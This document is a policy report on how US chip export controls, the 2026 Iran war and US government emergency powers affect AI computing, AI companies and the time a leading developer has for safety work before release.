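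China has also discouraged its own companies from relying on foreign suppliers. When H20 sales resumed in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chip and urged companies not to buy it. They have since considered stopping Chinese chip designers from using foreign fabs such as TSMC's. Avoiding foreign suppliers leaves Chinese developers with less computing power in the short run, because domestic fabs make fewer and slower chips. But it also guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and leaves the United States with less to cut off. Chinese AI developers can therefore lose access to foreign chips because of a decision by either government.

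### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to an opinion from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Bureau said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. A data center in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing without any controlled chip entering China.

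The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ends this. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, and indirect access through a middleman. If a data center buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, its owner needs a license at that point. The Bureau will judge applications case by case.

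The threshold for a large amount is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). By comparison, the data center that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI has computing power equivalent to 300,000 H100s. The threshold allows ordinary business software and small research projects but not the training of a leading model. Morrison Foerster notes that it applies to a single data center or to several that operate as a linked whole, so a Chinese company might stay within the rule by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work reasonably well for running many copies of a finished model but poorly for training a large one, which needs fast connections between chips.

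The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since companies can switch the same chips between running these systems and training language models.

The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a license. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the change to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia, according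 to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

The rule also requires fabs and packaging companies to presume that any advanced chip ordered by a designer without US approval is a controlled data center chip, unless they can show that it isn't. The Bureau has now removed some of the ways to show this for designers in countries that need a license. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips from TSMC through a partner abroad.

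### When the rule takes effect

News reports differed on whether the rule applied at once or after 90 days. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licenses. In the Bureau's text, the 90 days apply to data centers already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applied to new sales as soon as the Federal Register published it on November 19, with a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit.

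| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | The Bureau files the rule for public inspection |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| January 10, 2027 | The trade truce expires unless the two governments extend it |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | The 90 days end for data centers already serving Chinese companies |

A data center that misses the February deadline faces "future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an owner who wants to buy next year's chips, but it matters less to one who already has enough and would rather keep a Chinese customer.

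According to the Bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a Bureau rule written outside the Bureau. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also announced the latest extension of the truce, so his department is closely involved in the trade talks, which makes the rule easier to trade away.

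The rule also came the week after a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The administration had probably been working on the 132-page rule for longer than that, but the scandal may well have affected its timing. A forecaster who followed only trade policy would have had little chance of guessing the week.

### The Shenzhen summit and the truce

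China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

Two days later, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and the next day they held an hour of talks. Neither government announced a deal on chips or rare earths. China's account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls or the truce. Their two earlier summits in 2026 had produced, among other things, a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders expect to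 meet again in Miami in December, and analysts think any extension of the truce will wait until then.

One of the broadest chip controls since 2022 took effect on the day of a friendly summit, and the truce held. This suggests that both governments now treat chip controls as a normal irritant. But China had not yet carried out its threat when the summit ended, and advisers to Beijing describe a policy of holding back concessions as leverage for later. If the truce lapses in January, rare earths are the obvious place for China to retaliate.

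### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably contributed a great deal to the American lead in computing power, which is about seven to one by Epoch AI's figures. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but is held back by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power.

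It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and TSMC was ahead of Chinese fabs long before 2022. The best evidence that the controls hurt is that Chinese companies work to get around them. They would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they could get enough good ones at home.

Smuggling reduces the effect by an unknown amount. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to about $12 billion, and some of the chips involved may have gone to China, according to Johnson. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can say how many. Governments are trying to make smuggling riskier. Taiwan plans criminal penalties for breaking its own chip export controls, but penalties would not affect chips that Chinese companies rent legally.

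The controls have done much less to hold back the quality of Chinese models. If the world's computing power multiplies by 2.5 each year, a sevenfold lead is worth about two years of growth (ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1), but the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, which suggests that some of them want to use these models.

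Several things could explain why Chinese developers are two years behind in computing power but only a few months behind in model quality. They can learn from published American research, which saves them experiments. They can concentrate their chips on a few important models. They can also rent chips abroad, which a count of the chips inside China leaves out. The November rule targets only this renting. If renting has been important, the gap in model quality should widen during 2027, and if the gap doesn't widen, the other explanations will look stronger.

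Comparing countries' best models can also understate the gap in how much AI they can run. A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power can build an excellent model but still be unable to run nearly as many copies. This gap will matter more as AI does more AI research, because a developer with seven times as many automated researchers should move faster even if each is no better.

### Do controls buy time or speed up China's independence?

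Supporters argue that the controls give American developers time. China's fabs are years behind and cannot catch up quickly without the best tools. During those years, American developers can stay ahead and, if they choose, use part of their lead to work on safety.

Critics reply that the controls give China a reason to build the industry it lacks. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company would usually buy from Nvidia because Nvidia's chips were better. Now it may have to buy from Huawei, and its money pays for Huawei's next chip. Once China can supply itself, the United States will have lost both the Chinese market and the ability to threaten China with a cutoff.

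Both arguments can be right at different times. Suppose that without controls China would get 100 units of new computing power this year, half of it foreign, and that its supply would grow 1.8 times a year. With controls it gets only the 50 domestic units, but the extra investment makes them grow 2.2 times a year. The controls then leave China with less new computing power each year for about three and a half years (ln 2 ÷ ln (2.2 ÷ 1.8)), and with more after that. The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much faster China's chip industry grows because of the controls and how soon transformative AI arrives. Someone who expects it by 2029 should care mostly about the early years, while someone who expects it in the 2040s should worry more about the critics' argument.

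China's government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before 2022, so it would have sought independence anyway, though perhaps with less urgency. Banning chips alone would send customers to Huawei, but the controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Huawei can make for them, which partly addresses the criticism.

Changing export policy every few months is probably worse than keeping controls consistently strict or consistently loose. New restrictions remind Beijing that it cannot rely on American suppliers, and relaxing them later lets China buy the chips they were meant to keep out. US policy since April 2025 has had some of the drawbacks of both approaches.

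### When is an escalation a shock?

The time it takes for a government to reverse a control is the most useful evidence about whether a safety plan needs to react.

| Measure | Began | What happened next | Time before reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on chipmaking tools | October 2022 | Tightened since | None in four years |
| US limits on the best AI chips | October 2022 | H200 sales possible from January 2026 | Over three years |
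| US limits on high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Still in the regulations | None in two years |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Dropped before enforcement | Four months |
| US license requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Sales allowed in July | Three months |
| Chinese licenses for rare earths | April 2025 | Partly paused in late 2025, but shipments stayed low | Incomplete after 19 months |
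| US blacklist extension to subsidiaries | September 2025 | Suspended for a year | Six weeks |

Measures that one government could offer the other in a negotiation tended not to last. Limits on China's ability to make advanced chips have stayed in place because Washington believes they protect its military advantage and has been unwilling to trade them away. A formal pause in the rare-earth controls did not bring the metals back, which shows that announcements can be unreliable.

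An escalation is therefore a shock to a developer if its existing chips and contracts wouldn't last until a typical reversal of the measure, or if governments usually keep measures of that kind. The loss of Samsung's memory was a shock to Chinese chipmakers on both counts. Otherwise, an escalation is ordinary policy. An American company that loses sales in China for three months, for example, can easily wait for a reversal.

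If the Bureau refuses the licenses, the November rule will be a shock to a Chinese developer that trains its models in Malaysia, but ordinary policy to an American developer. Enforcement began three days after filing, and 90 days is too short to build a data center elsewhere. The rule might not last, given who wrote it, but the Chinese developer can't count on that.

This record comes mostly from one US administration during a long negotiation. It would be a poor guide to a crisis over Taiwan, when both governments would have much less interest in a deal. If the crisis became a war, a control that usually lasts three months in peacetime might stay in place until the war ended.

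### A plan that relies on a fixed lead

An ordinary change in chip policy could still upset an American safety plan such as Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. Suppose the company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Once its AI can do most AI research, it plans to stop improving the model for six months and study whether the model is safe, which leaves two months to spare.

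The eight months depend partly on how much computing power the Chinese developer has. Assume that half of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, which normally grows 2.5 times a year, and half from better methods. If the Chinese developer's computing power changes by a factor of *k*, the lead eventually shrinks by about:

6 × ln(*k*) / ln(2.5) months

The 6 is half of twelve months. When *k* is less than 1, the logarithm is negative and the lead grows. The same formula works for the American company, with the sign reversed.

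| What happens | Change in computing power | Lead | Left after six months of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 8 months | 2 months |
| China loses rented chips abroad | Chinese developer down 30% | 10.3 months | 4.3 months |
| The US allows more chip sales | Chinese developer up 50% | 5.3 months | None; 0.7 months short |
| The US drops most chip controls in a trade deal | Chinese developer doubles | 3.5 months | None; 2.5 months short |
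| China retaliates with rare earths | American company down 20% | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

The harm comes from relaxing export controls. A trade deal that lets China buy more H200s could put the company behind its competitor before the safety work is finished. The company would then have to choose between stopping that work early and giving up the lead. Almost everyone would see the deal as good news, and no one watching for a crisis would notice a problem.

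These changes would take months to appear, because the Chinese developer has to receive the chips, install them and train a model. A company that monitored the situation would therefore have time to adjust. It could remeasure its lead after every major rule change and promise to use a share of that lead for safety work, such as three-quarters, instead of a fixed six months. A lead of 5.3 months would then allow about four months of safety work, which is less than the company wanted but more than it would get by abandoning the pause.

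A commitment to spend a share of the lead on safety work is weaker than a commitment to spend a fixed period on it, and four months may not be enough to find out whether a model is safe. If the work needs six months, the plan depends on a government keeping its chip policy steady, and neither government has done that for long since 2025.

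## What did the 2026 war with Iran do to AI computing?

The 2026 war with Iran has hardly affected the supply of AI chips, even though shipping through the Strait of Hormuz is still not back to normal nine months after the fighting began. TSMC reported record profits in the middle of the war. AI computing suffered most in the Gulf states, where Iranian attacks damaged three data centers and led the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to rethink one of the world's largest AI projects. Chipmakers kept working largely because they could pay more than other buyers for gas and helium. Being able to outbid other buyers would help them little if China blockaded Taiwan.

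The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through it, according to *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026). Taiwan and South Korea burn gas from the Gulf in their power stations, and their chip factories use helium from Qatar.

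### Epoch AI's forecast of April 2026

Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) considered what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months, and rated five parts of the AI supply chain. Its author, who studies the economics of AI, called the claims about the war tentative.

| Part of the supply chain | Cause of disruption | Risk from a long war | Importance to AI |
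|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the United States | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas income, caution | High | Medium to high |

Fabs are rated low because their profit margins are high. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8 percent of Taiwan's total. That electricity cost roughly $3 billion at the average industrial price, and Epoch AI put the cost at under 3 percent of TSMC's revenue. TSMC keeps more than half its revenue as operating profit. If Nvidia sells a processor for $40,000, it pays its suppliers about $10,000, and making the chip costs TSMC about $5,000. Either company could absorb the added cost if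 TSMC's power bill doubled.

Epoch AI concluded that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production, whereas gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent. The tenfold figure is, if anything, cautious. If power costs are 3 percent of revenue and profit is 50 percent, the power bill would have to reach almost 18 times its old size (53 ÷ 3) to eliminate the profit.

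If a government rations electricity, chipmakers may not be able to get more by offering to pay more. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration other businesses before chipmakers. It also thought the United States might ensure Taiwan got enough gas, and Taiwan's government said a "major" gas-producing country had already promised supplies.

The argument about helium is similar. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. The Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium, and chipmaking uses 24 percent by one estimate. The remaining two-thirds would cover chipmakers' needs nearly three times over, if they outbid other buyers and could get the gas delivered.

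Expensive power also posed little threat to existing data centers. An Nvidia H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for over $15,000 a year. New projects in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, since a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could make some of them unviable. The United States was insulated because its gas export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid up the price of its gas.

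Epoch AI thought the greatest risk to AI computing was a drop in Gulf investment. Gulf investors had reportedly put about $300 billion into AI in total, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in a leaked memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. But Epoch AI estimated that the Gulf was investing only tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI investment might soon exceed $1 trillion a year. At $50 billion a year, the Gulf would provide about 5 percent of that $1 trillion.

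The forecast concluded that AI computing would keep expanding through a long closure, though some data centers would be canceled and less money would come from the Gulf. It excluded a wider regional war, fighting that spread to other parts of the world, and severe damage to the world economy. It also noted that lasting damage to oil and gas facilities could make the energy shock much worse.

### The strait after nine months

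The closure has lasted as long as Epoch AI feared. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, but five days later the US Navy began blockading Iranian shipping. The blockade paused from June 18 to July 13, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026).

By mid-November, total traffic through the strait was still about 65 percent below its pre-war level. But Schuler (2026) reports in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* that Gulf oil exports in October were only 26 percent below normal. Small tankers cross with their tracking systems off and transfer their cargo to larger ships on the other side. Iran has responded by attacking more ships, with 31 reported attacks in October, the most in any month of the war.

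Some of the escalation that Epoch AI left out of its forecast also happened. The conflict spread to the Red Sea in July, and Iranian strikes hit Qatar's infrastructure. Conditions were therefore worse than those the forecast covered, though the war has not caused the world economy to collapse.

### Gas and chip production

TSMC's net profit rose 68.7 percent from a year earlier to NT$763 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). Revenue rose 41 percent in dollars, to $46.7 billion, and the company expected between $52.3 billion and $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter. Its gross margin slipped from the previous quarter, but *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes this to growing shipments of chips made with TSMC's newest process. Higher prices can raise revenue without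 more chips, but TSMC would struggle to produce results like these if its fabs kept losing power.

South Korea's memory plants probably held up too, since a long stoppage there would have held back sales of AI chips.

The war made Taiwan's electricity more expensive to produce. Taipower, the state electricity company, estimated that fuel costs would rise by more than NT$120 billion in 2026 and blamed gas prices (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). But Taiwan's government kept much of the increase off customers' bills. In September it postponed a decision on electricity rates, left the existing ones in place through December and said it would seek NT$71.1 billion in public money (Liu, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*, 2026).

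The fabs have therefore not yet faced the full price rise, so the argument from margins has been only partly tested. It would almost certainly have held if they had. Paying all of Taipower's NT$120 billion increase for the whole island would have taken less than a sixth of TSMC's profit for a single quarter.

### Helium

Taiwan was badly exposed to a helium shortage. In 2025 it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

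Other governments then made the shortage worse. According to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026), Russia restricted helium exports in April and China temporarily banned them on July 10, a sign that Beijing did not expect the shortage to end soon. An export ban blocks sales even to chipmakers that could outbid other buyers, such as hospitals.

American helium filled much of the gap. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). But about 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still missing in early November (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*). TSMC's results suggest that the shortage fell mostly on other users, as Epoch AI had predicted.

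Asian fabs now depend more on a single friendly supplier. In October the US Energy Department classed helium as a critical material, which gives American producers more access to federal financing. The government could no longer draw on a national reserve because it had finished selling its helium system to a private company in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

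### Data centers as targets

In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Epoch AI described the targets as ordinary cloud facilities, not AI data centers.

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center under construction for OpenAI and the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site, whose location had not been public, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked during the war.

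Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for the campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defenses and backup power, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead with some extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

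Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy, but it could also make it less useful for training large models.

For most American developers, the war was not a shock in the sense used here, because it did not break any condition their safety plans relied on. A developer that had reserved Gulf data centers for its safety tests would have been in a worse position, because even with the chips and a valid contract, it could not have been sure the data centers would survive.

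### Gulf money and AI spending

Gulf governments have kept their AI projects going. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a technology forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain, a state-backed AI company, still planned to build more than six gigawatts of capacity. Humain was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors at home and abroad, which could reflect tighter state finances or be a normal way to pay for data centers.

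High prices have reduced the loss of oil income. A country that exports 26 percent less oil earns the same if the price is 35 percent higher (1 ÷ 0.74), and crude was still well above its pre-war price in November. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can also send some oil through pipelines that avoid the strait. Qatar, which depends on gas, has less protection. None of this makes up for the income the Gulf states lost earlier in the war, so Gulf funds may still cut their AI investments later.

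There is little sign that a shortage of Gulf money has slowed AI spending. TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue 12 to 16 percent above the third quarter's, and its growth comes largely from AI chips. This evidence is indirect, since other investors may have replaced Gulf money and customers ordered many of those chips months earlier. But it fits Epoch AI's view that the big American technology companies set the pace of AI spending.

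### What carries over to Taiwan

In the Iran war, chipmakers were rich customers competing for scarce supplies. If the world has 100 units of helium, loses 30 and needs 24 for chips, chipmakers can still get their 24 by outbidding other buyers. In a Taiwan blockade, the chips themselves would be missing. If AI companies normally bought 100 units of AI chips and only 20 remained, one company could get a larger share by paying more, but the total would still be 20. High prices would encourage companies to build new fabs, which takes years.

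TSMC's wealth would not protect its own supplies either, because whatever it offered for gas, a tanker would still have to reach port. At Hormuz, shippers and navies found ways to move most of the oil, which gives some hope. However, Iran's attacks on shipping have been weak compared with what China could do. One weekly report in November counted 308 crossings of the strait and five security incidents (about one for every 60 crossings), and no ship was reported sunk. In the wargames where China used submarines and mines, 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan sank unless American forces intervened. The workarounds at Hormuz also took months to develop, while Taiwan's gas would last about 10 days.

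Taiwan's response to the war will help more with another Hormuz crisis than with a blockade of Taiwan. Its state oil company will invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project and buy six million tons of gas a year once production begins, partly because the gas can be shipped directly across the Pacific (Enerdata, *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project*, 2026). Taiwan also plans 25 new gas-fired generating units, largely to power chipmaking and AI data centers (Chuang, *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*, 2026). Tankers from Alaska would avoid the Gulf, but a blockade could still stop them from reaching Taiwan, and the new units would require more deliveries.

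The attacks on data centers are more directly relevant. Estimates of how far a Taiwan crisis would set back AI usually assume that chips already installed elsewhere keep running. That assumption is reasonable for data centers in the United States, which are far from the fighting, but less so for those in Japan, because Chinese missiles hit Japan in some of the blockade wargames.

The war also shows how misleading a promising negotiation can be. In June, when the United States and Iran appeared close to a deal, Taiwan's state oil company said Qatari gas could start arriving in early September (Liu (2026), in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). The American blockade resumed in July, and by late September there was very little visible traffic through the strait. In a Taiwan crisis, each round of talks could similarly give an AI developer waiting for chips a reason to put off deciding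 which work to cut.

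## How would a crisis change government control of AI companies and secrecy?

In a crisis, the US government could decide within days who may use an AI company's models, and within weeks whose work runs first on the company's chips. It has much weaker authority to make a company retrain a model or keep training one the company wants to pause. In 2026, with no crisis over Taiwan, officials used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days and shut the company out of Pentagon contracts. Secrecy would probably spread more slowly than direct orders. It would harm safety work mainly by excluding outside and foreign researchers who check for mistakes.

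### The powers a president already has

None of these powers requires a declaration of war.

| Power | What triggers it | What it can compel | Status in early December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | A presidential judgment that national defense needs them | Serving the government first | Due to lapse on December 11 | Weak for products a company doesn't sell |
| Allocation | The same, plus a finding of scarcity to ration a civilian market | Sharing out chips or computing power | Due to lapse on December 11 | Almost unused since the Korean War |
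| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Freezing foreign deals and property | In force, but not for tariffs | Little hold over purely American business |
| Export control law | A Commerce Department finding of risk | Cutting off foreign users and staff | In force; used on AI models in June | Can't make a company serve anyone |
| Procurement pressure | A dispute with a supplier | Nothing directly, but the supplier loses business | Partly blocked in court | Officials may not punish criticism |
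| Classification | A finding that disclosure would harm national security | Silence, and clearances for staff | In force | Mostly covers the government's own information |

The two powers at the top of the table come from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law. The president can put defense orders ahead of all others whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An official places a "rated" order, and the company has to fill it before serving anyone else. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that an AI company would have to serve the government first, with the same model that other customers use. Agencies already use rated orders to buy software.

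Companies have little time to respond to rated orders under the Defense Production Act. In December 2026 the Interior Department issued rules for rated energy orders, adapted from the Energy Department's. A supplier generally has 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order, 10 for a higher-priority one and two for certain emergency orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Willful violations are a crime. The Commerce Department has similar rules for most other industries, including AI.

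Allocation goes further, letting the government decide how to divide a scarce good among everyone who wants it. During the Korean War, officials rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. To control a civilian market in this way, the government must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that it can't otherwise meet defense needs without causing real hardship. AI chips would probably meet that test in a blockade.

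Most of the DPA could lapse on December 11, 2026. A stopgap budget law extended it to that date from September 30, according to a draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and President Trump signed the law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A lapse would prevent agencies from awarding new rated contracts, though they could arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times but let most of it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

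A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and limit its priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit would restrain a president in an ordinary contract dispute but would hardly matter in a blockade, because the president could declare an emergency the same day.

The Defense Production Act no longer allows the government to seize property, a power that Congress let expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War. When war is imminent, older statutes let a president take over a plant that refuses military orders, but they were written for factories, and no court has applied them to an AI company. Full nationalization would therefore probably need a new law.

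A president's emergency economic powers come mainly from the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block payments, investments and other dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. During a blockade of Taiwan, he could freeze a Chinese investor's stake in an American AI company or forbid American cloud companies to serve Chinese customers. He couldn't use this law to tell an AI company how to divide its chips between customers and safety tests. The Supreme Court has struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, so courts may resist other ambitious uses of the law.

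### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

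Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a license. The department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking tools to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick also used a law about technology transfers to cover people who merely use a model, as Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out.

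The letter stayed secret, and accounts of why it was sent differ. Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered the flaws minor and said other developers' models had them too. Members of Congress had to work out the legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) identified it as section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers military intelligence.

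The government eased the order in stages. In late June it let approved organizations use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to DW. It had also promised to work with the government on standards and on how to release the two models. Officials had thus gained some influence over releases to Americans through a law about foreign access.

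Lutnick faced few checks on his decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution, but Anthropic negotiated instead and had its models back within three weeks.

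The June order was cautious, since it took models away from users over a fear of misuse. A government in a crisis could use the same power to withdraw a dangerous model faster than its developer would. It could also threaten to withdraw a model to get something else it wanted.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the Pentagon bought access to Anthropic's Claude models, it accepted the company's condition that the military not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless the company agreed by that Friday.

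It is unclear whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to agree. Rozenshtein thinks that depends on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. By default, the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contract limits was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government on this point.

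An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the DPA counts the development of critical technology as a service. Anthropic could answer that Congress never clearly gave the president this power, and perhaps that training decisions are a form of free speech. In 2016 a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a law that doesn't explicitly grant the power to compel production. The DPA does, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

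If Hegseth had issued the order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and asked a court to suspend it. Instead, when the deadline passed on February 27, he labeled the company a supply chain risk, just after Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its technology. This contradicted Hegseth's earlier threat, which he had made on the grounds that Claude was essential to national defense. The designation included a six-month transition period (Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*).

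The courts have given Anthropic partial protection:

- On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.
- In April, an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation, under a different law, stand for the time being. Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defense contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reports.
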